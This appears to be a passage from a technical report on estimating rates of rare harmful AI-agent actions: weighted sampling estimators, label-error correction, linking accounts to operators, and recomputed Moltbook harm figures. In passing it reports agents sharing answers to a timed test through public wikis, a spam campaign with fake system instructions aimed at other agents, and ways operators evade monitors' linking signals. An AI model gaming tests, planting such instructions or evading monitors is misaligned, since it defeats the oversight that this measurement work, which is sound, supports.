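A sample with no harmful actions still gives an upper limit on the harm rate. If the harm rate is p, the chance that n independently sampled actions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper confidence limit, a rule known as the rule of three. If 2,000 labeled actions are all harmless, the limit is 0.15%, which is 15 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

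The rule assumes that the labels are independent. If the 2,000 labels come from 20 random agents that each always or never do harm, they count as only 20 independent labels, and the upper limit for the share of harmful agents is about 14%.

Measuring a rate takes far more data than putting an upper limit on it. According to *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), YouTube needs about 100 violating videos in a sample to get within 20% of the true rate. The standard error of a rare count is roughly its square root, so a count of 100 has a standard error of 10 and a 95% interval of about 20% either way. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that this precision takes 9,508 random labels at a rate of 1% and 95,941 at 0.1%. At 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives about 960,000. A monitor with only a few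 thousand labels therefore has to sample likely harm more often and then correct its estimate for the uneven sampling.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The correction divides each observation by its chance of selection. An agent with a 1 in 100 chance of selection represents 100 agents, so each of its harmful actions counts as 100.

Two estimators do this in slightly different ways. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator uses the draw probability pᵢ, the chance that a single draw picks unit i. If the monitor makes n draws and returns each unit to the pool afterwards, the estimated total is

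(1/n) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

where yᵢ is the quantity of interest, such as an agent's number of harmful actions. A unit that comes up twice counts twice. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses the inclusion probability πᵢ, the chance that the unit enters the sample at all, and counts each unit once:

Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

With n draws of this kind, πᵢ is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n.

Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* illustrates both estimators with three farms that grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total. Each of two draws picks one farm, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the draws pick the farms that grew 11 and 6, Hansen–Hurwitz estimates the total as (11/0.3 + 6/0.2)/2, or 33.3. Those farms' inclusion probabilities are 0.51 and 0.36, so Horvitz–Thompson gives 11/0.51 + 6/0.36, or 38.2. Over all possible samples, both estimators average exactly 42, but the standard deviation is 5.9 for Hansen–Hurwitz and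 12.1 for Horvitz–Thompson. Hansen–Hurwitz does better here because the harvests are roughly proportional to the draw probabilities.

If yᵢ were exactly proportional to pᵢ, yᵢ/pᵢ would be the same for every farm and any sample would give the right total, which is the reason for sampling in proportion to size. For agents, the obvious size is the number of actions. Suppose a monitor of the example population draws 100 agents, labels everything they did and estimates the total number of harmful actions. The standard error is about 22% of all actions if every agent has the same chance of selection, and 0.9% if the chance is proportional to activity. The gain is this large because the most harmful agents are also very active. For a harm unrelated to activity, this design would have no such advantage.

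### Basu's elephants

An unbiased estimator can still give absurd answers. Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, imagines a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The owner chooses Sambo, whose weight was average three years ago, and plans to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. The circus statistician objects that the choice isn't random. They compromise on a draw that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

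The draw picks Sambo, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate is 4.04 tonnes for the whole herd. If the draw had picked Jumbo, who weighs perhaps 6 tonnes, the estimate would have been 29,400 tonnes. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimate equals the herd's true weight, but no single draw gives a sensible answer.

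The method fails because the probabilities have nothing to do with the weights. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe a reply by the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, who proposed a ratio estimator. It needs a known size aᵢ for every unit, such as the elephants' old weights, with a known total A:

A × (Σ yᵢ/pᵢ) / (Σ aᵢ/pᵢ)

When the sample is a single elephant, the selection probabilities cancel. If that elephant is Sambo, the estimate is 50 times his weight, as the owner wanted. If it is Jumbo, the estimate is the herd's old total weight multiplied by the ratio of Jumbo's current weight to his old weight. This estimator is slightly biased.

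A ratio estimate also limits the error from a stratum jumper, like the agent whose 15,000 harmful actions counted as 1.5 million. It divides by the weighted number of actions instead of the known total, so that agent's 50,000 actions count as 5 million in the denominator. The estimated rate then can't exceed the highest harm rate of any sampled agent. Here that limit is 30%, which is still far too high.

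Weight trimming is a cruder remedy, in which the analyst caps the weights. With a cap of 20, for instance, an agent that would have counted 50 times counts only 20 times. Estimates vary less, but trimmed totals are too low on average, because the trimmed agents count for fewer agents than they represent.

### Drawing by risk score

A monitor can base its sampling on a classifier that scores how likely each action is to be harmful, instead of on activity. In another invented log, 100 of a million actions are harmful. A classifier flags 10,000 actions, including 80 of the harmful ones.

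Liu shows that the best probability of drawing an item is proportional to the item's weight in the rate, multiplied by the square root of the fraction of items with the same score that are harmful. Here harm is about 400 times as common among flagged actions as among unflagged ones, so the monitor should draw a flagged action 20 times as often as an unflagged one. The table compares ways of dividing 2,000 labels.

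| Labels from flagged actions | Harmful actions found, on average | Weight of each unflagged action | Standard error of the total (true total 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (simple random sample) | 0.2 | 500 | 224 |
| 17% (square-root rule) | 2.7 | 595 | 120 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 990 | 144 |
| 99% | 15.8 | 49,500 | 995 |

The last design finds the most harm but gives by far the worst estimate. It labels only 20 of the 990,000 unflagged actions, so a single harmful action among those 20 would add 49,500 to the estimated total, much as sampling Jumbo would have inflated the estimate of the herd's weight.

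Even the best design has a standard error larger than the true total, mainly because the classifier missed 20 of the 100 harmful actions. If it had missed only one, the standard error would be about 45. The harm a classifier misses therefore affects the standard error more than the share of its flags that are correct.

Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample without using the scores. At 20%, no action can weigh more than five times what it would in a simple random sample. In the table's last design, this reduces the standard error from 995 to about 220. Unlike trimming, it adds no bias. It also protects against people who learn to get past the classifier, since the monitor keeps sampling low-scoring items.

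### Pinterest's daily measurements

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that fall on violating content:

1. Every item with at least one view that day gets a weight, w = C × (s + ε), where C is its number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The tiny constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. An item without a score can get the day's median.
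2. As the items stream past, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each and computes a key, −ln(u)/w. It keeps the m items with the smallest keys. If u is 0.5, an item with weight 1 gets a key of 0.69 and an item with weight 10 gets 0.069, so heavier items tend to stay. This is weighted reservoir sampling, and it needs memory for only m items however long the stream is.
3. A language model labels each sampled item, following a written policy that human experts have reviewed.
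4. A ratio estimator undoes the oversampling:

Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ)

where Yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the item's weight divided by the sum of all weights. Views appear in both Cᵢ and pᵢ and cancel out. Each label therefore counts roughly in inverse proportion to its risk score, so an item with a score of 0.9 counts about a ninth as much as one with 0.1. A monitor who wants an action-weighted rate for agents can set C to 1 for every action.

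The score affects only which items the system labels. If the score gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

In three policy areas, adding the risk score made violations 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in the sample as they were when items were drawn by views alone. The estimate's precision doesn't improve by the same factor. In a simulation with 300,000 items and 10,000 labels, the score raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. Without the score, the same narrowing would take about 3.4 times as many labels.

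Pinterest also tracks two diagnostics, the number of violations in the sample and an effective sample size for unequal weights:

(Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

where aᵢ is Cᵢ/pᵢ. Either can mislead alone. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the simulated sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the labels. When they made the scores less accurate instead, the effective sample size hardly changed, but the interval widened by 63% because the sample contained fewer violations.

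Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates. The simulations show that the method works on artificial data when the score is useful.

Confidence intervals can be too narrow with these designs when the low-risk group contains few violations. In an example by Liu with 10,000 labels, that group contains 6.7 violations on average. About a third of the time it contains five or fewer, and the calculated standard error is then at least 9% too small. Taking fewer labels from low-risk items makes this worse. YouTube's interval adds a small, adjustable number of imaginary labels to each risk group. Waymo, which runs self-driving cars, also has to estimate rates of rare events from unequal samples. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator for this in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle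 Evaluation* and develop a model to quantify its uncertainty.

Unfinished reviews can also bias the estimated rate. If reviewers start with the highest-scoring items, the unlabeled items are mostly low-risk, and the average over finished reviews is too high. Grouping items by score and weighting each group by its known share of the population removes this bias, as long as harmful and harmless items with the same score are equally likely to be unfinished.

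### Stratifying by views or scores

Stratified sampling is a simpler way to oversample likely harm, because everything in a stratum has the same chance of selection. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* covers the last quarter of 2021 and states that the company used stratified or random sampling to select views, depending on how often content was viewed. At least two people reviewed each sampled item, and a third settled disagreements. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda on Facebook, Meta published only an upper limit, "at most 0.05%". A simple random sample of 6,000 views with no violations would support that limit by the rule of three.

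The accounting firm EY examined the published figures and found them fairly stated, but it gave no opinion on the description of the sampling method. The description leaves out how Meta formed its strata, so readers can't work out from it how much precision the strata added.

Wei and colleagues tested stratification by risk score for a legal purpose. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, but that number can be nearly meaningless. A simple keyword filter they built was right about 95% of the time on 1.7 million news comments, yet it caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They argue that platforms should report the second figure, called recall. To estimate recall, a platform has to find out what share of the comments it left up are toxic, which was 4.1% here.

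The researchers sorted the remaining comments by a classifier's score into groups of equal size, labeled a few from each, and used the results to decide how many more to label in each group. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. On six Reddit forums, where they looked for personal attacks, the method needed an estimated 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. In the forum with the fewest attacks, where they made up about 1.5% of comments, it needed 5,027 labels, compared with 7,591 for random sampling.

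These savings are smaller than in Pinterest's simulation, but the Reddit classifier was trained on data from a different forum. Stratification still gave unbiased estimates because people supplied the labels. Using more groups didn't help when toxicity was rare, because each group then had too few early labels to estimate how much its comments varied.

### Following up a harmful find

After finding one harmful action, monitors often look at everything else the agent did. Thompson (1989) formalised this kind of follow-up in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*. The researcher draws a random sample and adds the neighbours of any unit that meets a chosen condition. If any of those neighbours also meet the condition, the researcher adds their neighbours too, and so on. Thompson had surveys of rare birds and mineral deposits in mind, where neighbours are adjacent plots of land. For agents, an action's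 neighbours can be all other actions by the same agent.

If each harmful action found leads to labeling everything its agent did, the plain average of all the labels is biased upward, because those agents' other actions are more likely than average to be harmful. In the example population, a random sample of 2,000 actions typically includes 69 harmful ones, 60 by the two harmful hyperactive agents and nine by nine other agents. Labeling everything those 11 agents did brings the total to about 105,000 labeled actions, 29% of them harmful, compared with a true rate of 3.45%.

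Thompson gives several unbiased alternatives. The simplest uses only the original 2,000 labels. A version of Horvitz–Thompson also uses the added ones. It divides each agent's number of harmful actions, h, by the chance that the original sample would include at least one of them:

1 − (1 − h/N)^n

where N is the number of actions in the log and n is the size of the original sample. For a hyperactive agent with 15,000 harmful actions this chance is practically 1, so the agent counts once. For a regular agent with four it is 0.8%, so each one found stands for about 125. Harmless actions that entered only through the follow-up don't count.

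This reduces the standard error from 0.41 to about 0.15 percentage points, but a simple random sample of 105,000 actions would have a standard error of about 0.05 points. Thompson found a similar limitation. The adaptive design was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as random sampling for counting objects in a rare and tightly clustered population. But it was worse than random sampling for recording only whether each plot of a less tightly clustered population had any objects, unless the original sample covered at least an eighth of the plots.

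Meeden and Qureshi (2024), in *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach*, also point out that the unbiased estimate is zero when the original sample contains no positive units, so it tends to be too high when the sample contains many. They propose an estimator that assumes from the start that positives are rare, and it did better in their simulations. But those simulations excluded samples with almost no positives, which a monitor of rare harm will see most often.

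The follow-up is more useful for investigating agents than for measuring a rate. A monitor can read everything a harmful agent did and still compute the rate from the original sample.

### Correcting for label errors

All these methods assume correct labels, but a language model makes mistakes, and for rare harms false alarms do the most damage. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of harmful actions that the model labels harmful, and f the share of harmless actions that it labels harmful. Then

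measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

The table uses a model that catches 90% of harmful actions and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of "harmful" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 3.45% | 4.07% | 24% |
| 0.5% | 1.45% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% |

At a true rate of 0.5%, the measured rate is almost three times the true rate, and most of the cases counted as harmful are harmless. At a true rate of 0.01%, the measured rate is almost entirely error.

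If the monitor knows r and f, solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

For the table's third row, the corrected rate is (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.5%. But the monitor has to estimate f too. If people check 2,000 harmless actions and find that the model mislabeled 20, the standard error of f is 0.22 points. That error alone gives the corrected rate a 95% interval from about 0% to 1%. Making the interval a fifth as wide would require checking about 50,000 harmless actions.

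Pinterest therefore publishes uncorrected rates unless false positives become a substantial problem, roughly when f reaches a tenth of the measured rate. Changing the labeling model can also shift the rate. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's false-positive rate was 2.7 points lower than a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 3.3 points higher.

The monitor should check the model's labels on a random part of the same sample, with the same weights, rather than on a convenient set of test cases. Suppose a model wrongly labels one harmless post as harmful, and a hyperactive agent in the example population has repeated that post 50,000 times. The mistake adds five percentage points to the action-weighted rate. A test set with one action from each agent would contain one error in 11,010 actions, so the model would look almost perfect.

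For a rare harm, it is often easier to have people check every action that the model labels harmful. If the model from the table labels 2,000 randomly sampled actions and the true rate is 0.5%, people check about 29 actions, of which nine are actually harmful. If they make no mistakes, they remove all the false positives. The estimated rate is then about 0.45%, which is slightly too low because the model still misses a tenth of the harmful actions.

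## When many accounts belong to one actor

Sampling whole agents, stratifying by author and following up a harmful agent all depend on knowing which actions have the same author. Account names can be misleading, because one operator may run thousands of accounts and one company's API account may carry the traffic of many agents. Most rates and designs rely on authorship, but a simple random sample of actions still gives a sound estimate of this month's action-weighted rate without it.

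### Signs that accounts are linked

Wiz counted Moltbook's roughly 17,000 owners from the site's unprotected database, but researchers with only public data have to infer which accounts share an operator.

Li grouped agents whose names matched after removing numbers and common endings such as "bot". Of 22,020 early agents, 31% belonged to a group of three or more. Some groups look like one operator's numbered series, such as the 167 agents named "coalition_node". But 125 agents were grouped under "Gpt", a name that many unrelated people could have chosen. Li also found that 30.9% of the X accounts listed as owners had no followers, which suggests throwaway accounts, although the accounts of people who joined X only to register an agent would look the same.

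*Agents in the Wild* (2026) used four signs to identify agents that might belong to one actor: identical text under different names, activity in the same ten-minute windows, numbered names, and agents commenting on their own posts. It found at least one sign in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%). That total is hard to interpret because it includes 1,183 agents that commented on their own posts, which isn't evidence of a second account. In the largest case, agents under 136 names posted 2,411 identical copies of a token command. Token commands have to follow a fixed format, so 136 unrelated actors who wanted the same token would also have posted identical text.

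Shared timing can be misleading too. An agent that posts at every half-hour heartbeat always uses the same one of the three ten-minute windows in each half hour, so one in three pairs of such agents would match perfectly by chance. Even a test that wrongly links only one pair in a million would produce about 370 false links among 27,270 agents, because they form 372 million pairs.

Real links can also be brief. In *MoltGraph*, 98.33% of detected coordination episodes lasted less than 24 hours, so a link that is obvious on one day may disappear in a month's averages.

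### Who controlled the four accounts

Li concludes that one person controlled the four accounts that flooded Moltbook with comments on 5 February. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. The accounts also chose similar targets. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters.

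Separate scripts could produce short gaps if each answered new posts immediately. But these accounts commented an average of about 12 minutes after a post went up, so separate scripts would also have needed similar delays. The shared date is weaker evidence because other accounts were also busy that day. One account that Li doesn't link to the four wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

Li also compared the comments' text using a score for similarity in meaning. Comments from the same account had an average score of 0.157 for the four accounts, compared with 0.258 for typical commenters. Li calls this greater variety "counter to the single-operator hypothesis", but it is weak evidence because one operator can easily have a language model vary its comments. Comments from different accounts among the four were about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account. Four operators with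 their own prompts would probably have given each account a more distinct style. A single controller seems more likely than four, but Li had no payment or login records to confirm it.

Whether the four accounts are one cluster affects precision. If they are, their contribution to the size-weighted mean in Li's data rises from about 12,100 comments to 42,600, and the design effect could be up to 3.5 times as large for the same intraclass correlation.

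### Missing authors and hidden operators

In Li's data, 39% of comments have no author name. Li suggests that the platform generated them automatically or that someone was hiding their source, but a data collection fault could also explain the missing names. The four accounts wrote about 29% of all comments if none of the unnamed ones were theirs, and 68% if all of them were. A monitor can still sample unnamed actions individually as a separate stratum, because this doesn't require knowing who took them.

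Companies that provide AI models have a similar problem. Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, and has called for industry-wide research on how to do so while protecting privacy. Even a perfect record of sessions wouldn't show which customers were working together.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each. A list of accounts would show thousands of moderately active customers, but if Anthropic's attribution is right, they belonged to just three actors, and MiniMax alone was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges.

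### What splitting an agent does to the figures

Suppose the operator of one of the two harmful hyperactive agents in the example population spreads the agent's 50,000 actions over 500 accounts. Each account then takes 100 actions, 30 of them harmful. The last column of the table shows the results if the operators of all ten hyperactive agents do the same and each agent's harm rate stays unchanged.

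| Measure | No split | One harmful agent split | All ten split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 11,010 | 11,509 | 16,000 |
| Share of actions by the busiest 1% | 54% | 49% | 6% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Action-weighted rate | 3.45% | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| Agent-weighted rate, by account | 0.55% | 1.83% | 2.25% |
| Accounts above the take-all cutoff of 5,000 actions | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Size-weighted mean | 25,161 | 22,666 | 211 |
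| Design effect when labeling everything from randomly drawn accounts | 5,900 | 5,300 | 50 |
| Standard error for agents in general, from the complete log (points) | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.09 |

Splitting one hyperactive agent into many accounts hardly changes the measures of concentration, because nine hyperactive agents remain. But it more than triples the agent-weighted rate without changing any action. The harmful share after excluding the hyperactive accounts also rises, from 0.90% to 3.55%.

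The 500 accounts fall into the same stratum as the light agents, which raises that stratum's harmful share from 0.5% to 10.3%. Suppose the monitor still expects 0.5% there and divides 2,000 labels by Neyman allocation. The stratum gets 289 labels, and the standard error of the overall rate is 0.31 points, compared with 0.21 before the split. The estimate remains unbiased, but about 30 of the 289 labels would be harmful, from nearly as many accounts, so the monitor may mistake one actor's activity for widespread misbehavior by small agents.

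Splitting also makes the operator easier to find. A random sample of 100 accounts has a 99% chance of including at least one of the 500, up from 0.9% for the original agent. The lower design effect in the last column is therefore a real gain for estimating this month's rate.

For conclusions about agents in general, the gain in precision is only apparent. If all ten agents split and the monitor treats their accounts as independent, the standard error falls from 1.9 points to 0.09, even though the same ten operators still control half of the actions. Clustering by operator would give a standard error of 1.9 points in every column.

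### Nested clusters and shared causes

Actions belong to agents, agents to operators, and many operators use the same model or instruction file. Correlation can arise at each level. Suppose a monitor labels m actions from each agent and includes a agents per operator. The design effect is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + m(a − 1)ρ₂

where ρ₁ is the correlation between two actions by the same agent, and ρ₂ is the correlation between actions by different agents of the same operator. Take 20 labels from each of 100 agents, with ρ₁ at 0.05. If the agents are independent, the 2,000 labels are worth about 1,030. If ten operators run ten agents each and ρ₂ is 0.04, they are worth about 220.

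Operators' instructions are one reason for such correlation. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so harmful posts may reflect the operator's wishes. If an operator copies one file to 50 agents, the harm from all 50 accounts has a single cause.

Agents with different operators may also fail together if they run the same model. If a misleading web page tricks one of them into revealing a password, it will probably trick others that read it. Suppose this gives any two agents' actions a correlation of c. For conclusions about agents in general, labeling one action from each of n agents then gives an effective sample size of

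n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

which can never exceed 1/c. With c at 0.01, even a million agents are worth at most 100 independent ones. A monitor can't measure this correlation from agents that all use one version of one model, and needs data from several models or versions.

Agents can also become alike by copying one another. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small public wikis, and used them to share answers to a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses 13,661 of these edits, made under 3,099 usernames that the agents chose themselves. All the agents came from one company's test infrastructure, so counting usernames would greatly overstate the number of operators.

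New agents tended to choose pages, names and wording in proportion to how common each was in what they could see. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it. The 1,201 agents that worked on the test pages built their names from only 256 distinct pieces. Where there were two competing ways to write something, two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two on different pages. The logs don't record what each agent read, so De Marzo and colleagues infer the copying from what was visible.

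If agents with different operators copy one another in the same way, a page can be a cluster that includes agents from several operators. Similar names would then be poor evidence that agents share an operator.

### Grouping accounts and comparing the results

Platforms have better evidence for linking accounts than outsiders do. Anthropic linked the fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and network connection data. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

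A monitor can turn such links into clusters by connecting any two accounts that share a sign and treating each connected group as belonging to one operator. But weak links can chain unrelated accounts together. If A and B share a payment card, and B and C share a network address, all three end up in one group even though A and C have nothing in common. Resellers make this a practical problem. Anthropic describes one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed their traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

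Because no grouping is certain, the monitor should report results under several. One could treat every account as separate, another could join accounts with strong evidence of a common owner, such as a shared payment method, and a third could join accounts with any sign of one. After one agent in the example population splits into 500 accounts, the first grouping gives an average harm rate of 1.83%. If the second correctly reunites the 500 accounts, it gives 0.55%. If the third also merges all 10,000 light agents because they use the same hosting company, it gives 1.05%. The action-weighted rate is 3.45% under all three, but its standard error as an estimate for agents in general depends on the grouping.

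The monitor should also add up each group's actions before deciding which agents belong in the take-all stratum. Some operators will still escape detection, because those who know which signs a monitor uses can try to avoid them. The monitor should therefore recheck the links regularly and not treat unlinked accounts as proven independent.

### Identifiers for agents

Identifiers would let monitors directly record some of the links between accounts that belong to one actor. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID would contain a unique code and could include the company running the system, past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. If an agent made scam calls through many sub-agents, investigators could follow the links back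 to the original agent. Ordinary access tokens can't be used to trace these links across different services.

An ID for each instance wouldn't show how many operators there are, because one operator could start a thousand sessions and get a thousand IDs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that also link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to a real person or company, and compares it to license plates on cars.

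The objection is that such records threaten privacy. The times and details of an agent's actions could reveal its user even without a name. Hackers could steal a company's list of users and IDs, or a government could demand it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers and endanger people whose identities become public.

Under both proposals, an agent's ID need not reveal its user's identity to everyone. A trusted intermediary could keep the user's name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues would use IDs mainly in high-stakes settings, such as large financial transactions, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

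A monitor forming clusters needs even less information, because it only has to know whether two agents share an operator. The intermediary could give each operator a different code on each platform. This would reduce the privacy risk but not eliminate it, since the intermediary would still hold the names.

IDs would also not reliably identify every agent's operator. People can lend or steal them, and someone who runs an agent on a home computer may have no company to issue one. Operators with something to hide have the most reason to avoid using an ID. A monitor should therefore sample agents without IDs as a separate stratum, instead of assuming that they behave like agents with IDs.

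## Safety figures published for Moltbook, recomputed

Published figures for harmful or unsafe content on Moltbook range from about 4% to 28.7%. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted, how they labeled it and which posts they had. A few accounts also produced much of the harmful content, and the published numbers are detailed enough to estimate how much those accounts changed the rates.

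### The published figures

Jiang and colleagues, 10a Labs in *When Agents Talk*, and Zerhoudi and colleagues use nearly the same definition of harm. All three count content as harmful if it is toxic (such as insults or hate speech), manipulative (such as appeals to fear or demands for obedience) or malicious (such as scams or attempts to steal passwords).

The other studies measure something else. *Agents in the Wild* counts posts on safety-related topics and separately searches for attacks. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) counts posts containing words that might prompt another agent to act. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) measures whether posts sound positive or negative.

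| Source | Window (2026) | Items | Left out | What counts | Labeling method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 27–31 January | 44,376 posts | 35 posts the model couldn't process | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | GPT-5.2 | 18.6% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 28 January–13 February | 228,684 posts | – | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | Language model | 18.28% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 2,494,810 posts and comments | 69% of the items collected | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | Similarity to labeled posts | 27.6% |
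| *Agents in the Wild* | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 posts | – | Safety-related topic | Keywords | 28.7% |
| *Agents in the Wild* | 28 January–5 February | 483,065 posts and comments | – | Attack | Text patterns | About 4% |
| Manik and Wang | One archive snapshot | 39,026 posts | – | Any action word | Word list | 18.4% |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January–7 February | 232,000 posts | Under 0.01% of text fields | Negative sentiment | Sentiment model | 13.9% |

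Three of the figures are close to 18%, but they don't confirm a single rate. Manik and Wang didn't measure harm, and the other two studies found very different mixtures of toxic, manipulative and malicious posts.

### Differences in definition

The 28.7% in *Agents in the Wild* is the share of posts that match keywords on six subjects, including security, ethics and consciousness. It includes posts that warn about malware as well as posts that spread it, and posts about whether agents are conscious. The same paper's attack detector flagged only about 4% of content, so the difference in definition alone changes the figure about sevenfold.

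Manik and Wang flag any post with at least one word or phrase from a list that includes "use", "run" and "should", so a post containing "I use Python" is flagged. Longer posts are more likely to contain such a word by chance. If one word in 500 were on the list, about 7% of 34-word posts and 25% of 147-word posts would be flagged. Manik and Wang say their score isn't meant to identify harmful intent.

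Negative sentiment is a poor measure of harm as well. A frustrated bug report can be negative, while a cheerful scam is positive.

Even counts of leaked API keys, the passwords that programs use, depend on the search method. *Agents in the Wild* found 572 matches for API keys in nine days of data. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched about 16 times as many posts and comments and found only 26 matches for API keys and similar access tokens, so the search patterns must have been very different. Zerhoudi and colleagues also tried to verify their matches and confirmed none as valid, though some may have expired before the test.

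### Different labels under one definition

The three studies that share a definition still disagree about which kind of harm is most common:

| Label | Jiang and colleagues | *When Agents Talk* | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| All harmful | 18.6% | 18.3% | 27.6% |

Manipulative posts make up 70% of the harmful posts that 10a Labs counted. When experts checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that the category may be too broad. If half of the manipulative posts were harmless, the overall rate of harmful posts would fall from 18.3% to 11.8%.

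Zerhoudi and colleagues labeled their data by similarity to posts that Jiang and colleagues had already labeled. They used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each label, they sorted the already labeled posts into 20 groups and computed the center of each group. They gave each new post or comment the label of the nearest center.

This method gives every label 20 centers, however common it is, so a borderline text can easily get a rare label. That may be one reason the share of safe content fell from 73% in Jiang and colleagues' data to 39% here, while malicious content rose fivefold. Some of the change could be real, because the newer data cover five more weeks and consist mostly of comments.

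Errors in the original labels also carry over. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that two human experts labeled all 44,376 of the earlier posts, but Jiang and colleagues say that the experts labeled 381 and that GPT-5.2 labeled the full set after matching the experts' labels 91.86% of the time.

### Posts missing from the data

*When Agents Talk* covers 228,684 posts, probably about a third or less of what agents posted in that period. Li, Li and Zhou's count up to 8 February and the surge on 9 February already add up to about 661,000.

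Nearly all posts on 9 February were short token commands, which a classifier might well label harmless. If all the missing posts were harmless, the rate for the whole period would be at most 6.3% instead of 18.3%. The true rate is probably between these figures, but calculating it requires labels for the missing posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues computed their 27.6% rate of harmful content after filtering, which left 31% of the posts and comments they had collected. The rate for the full collection would be 8.6% if everything they left out was harmless, and 77% if all of it was harmful. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how little we can infer about the full collection from the 27.6%.

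### Two accounts on 31 January

10a Labs traced 7,179 posts to two spam campaigns on 31 January. Both came from the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which one operator probably controlled.

The first campaign made 5,295 posts repeating a slogan that ended "No more humans", 4,999 of them within one minute at 16:06 UTC. The second began with a friendly greeting and contained fake system instructions meant to make other agents upvote and follow the accounts. It produced 1,884 posts in bursts over several hours, including 1,018 in one minute.

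These posts are 3.1% of the data in *When Agents Talk*. If the classifier labeled all of them harmful, they are 17% of the harmful posts, and the rate without them is

(41,793 − 7,179) / (228,684 − 7,179) = 15.6%

The ordinary 95% interval for the published rate of 18.28% would extend 0.16 percentage points to each side. Removing two of the roughly 39,500 accounts changes the rate by about 17 times that margin.

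The assumption that every campaign post counted as harmful may be wrong, because language models sometimes label near-identical texts differently. The two accounts made 6,018 posts in the hour starting at 16:00, but Jiang and colleagues counted only 4,995 harmful posts from all accounts in that hour. If their data include all 6,018, GPT-5.2 must have labeled at least 1,023 of them harmless, even though each campaign repeated much the same message. If the classifier in *When Agents Talk* had labeled all 7,179 campaign posts harmless, removing them would raise the paper's rate to 18.9%. The classifier is unlikely to have done so, since 10a Labs describes the posts as hostile, manipulative or deceptive.

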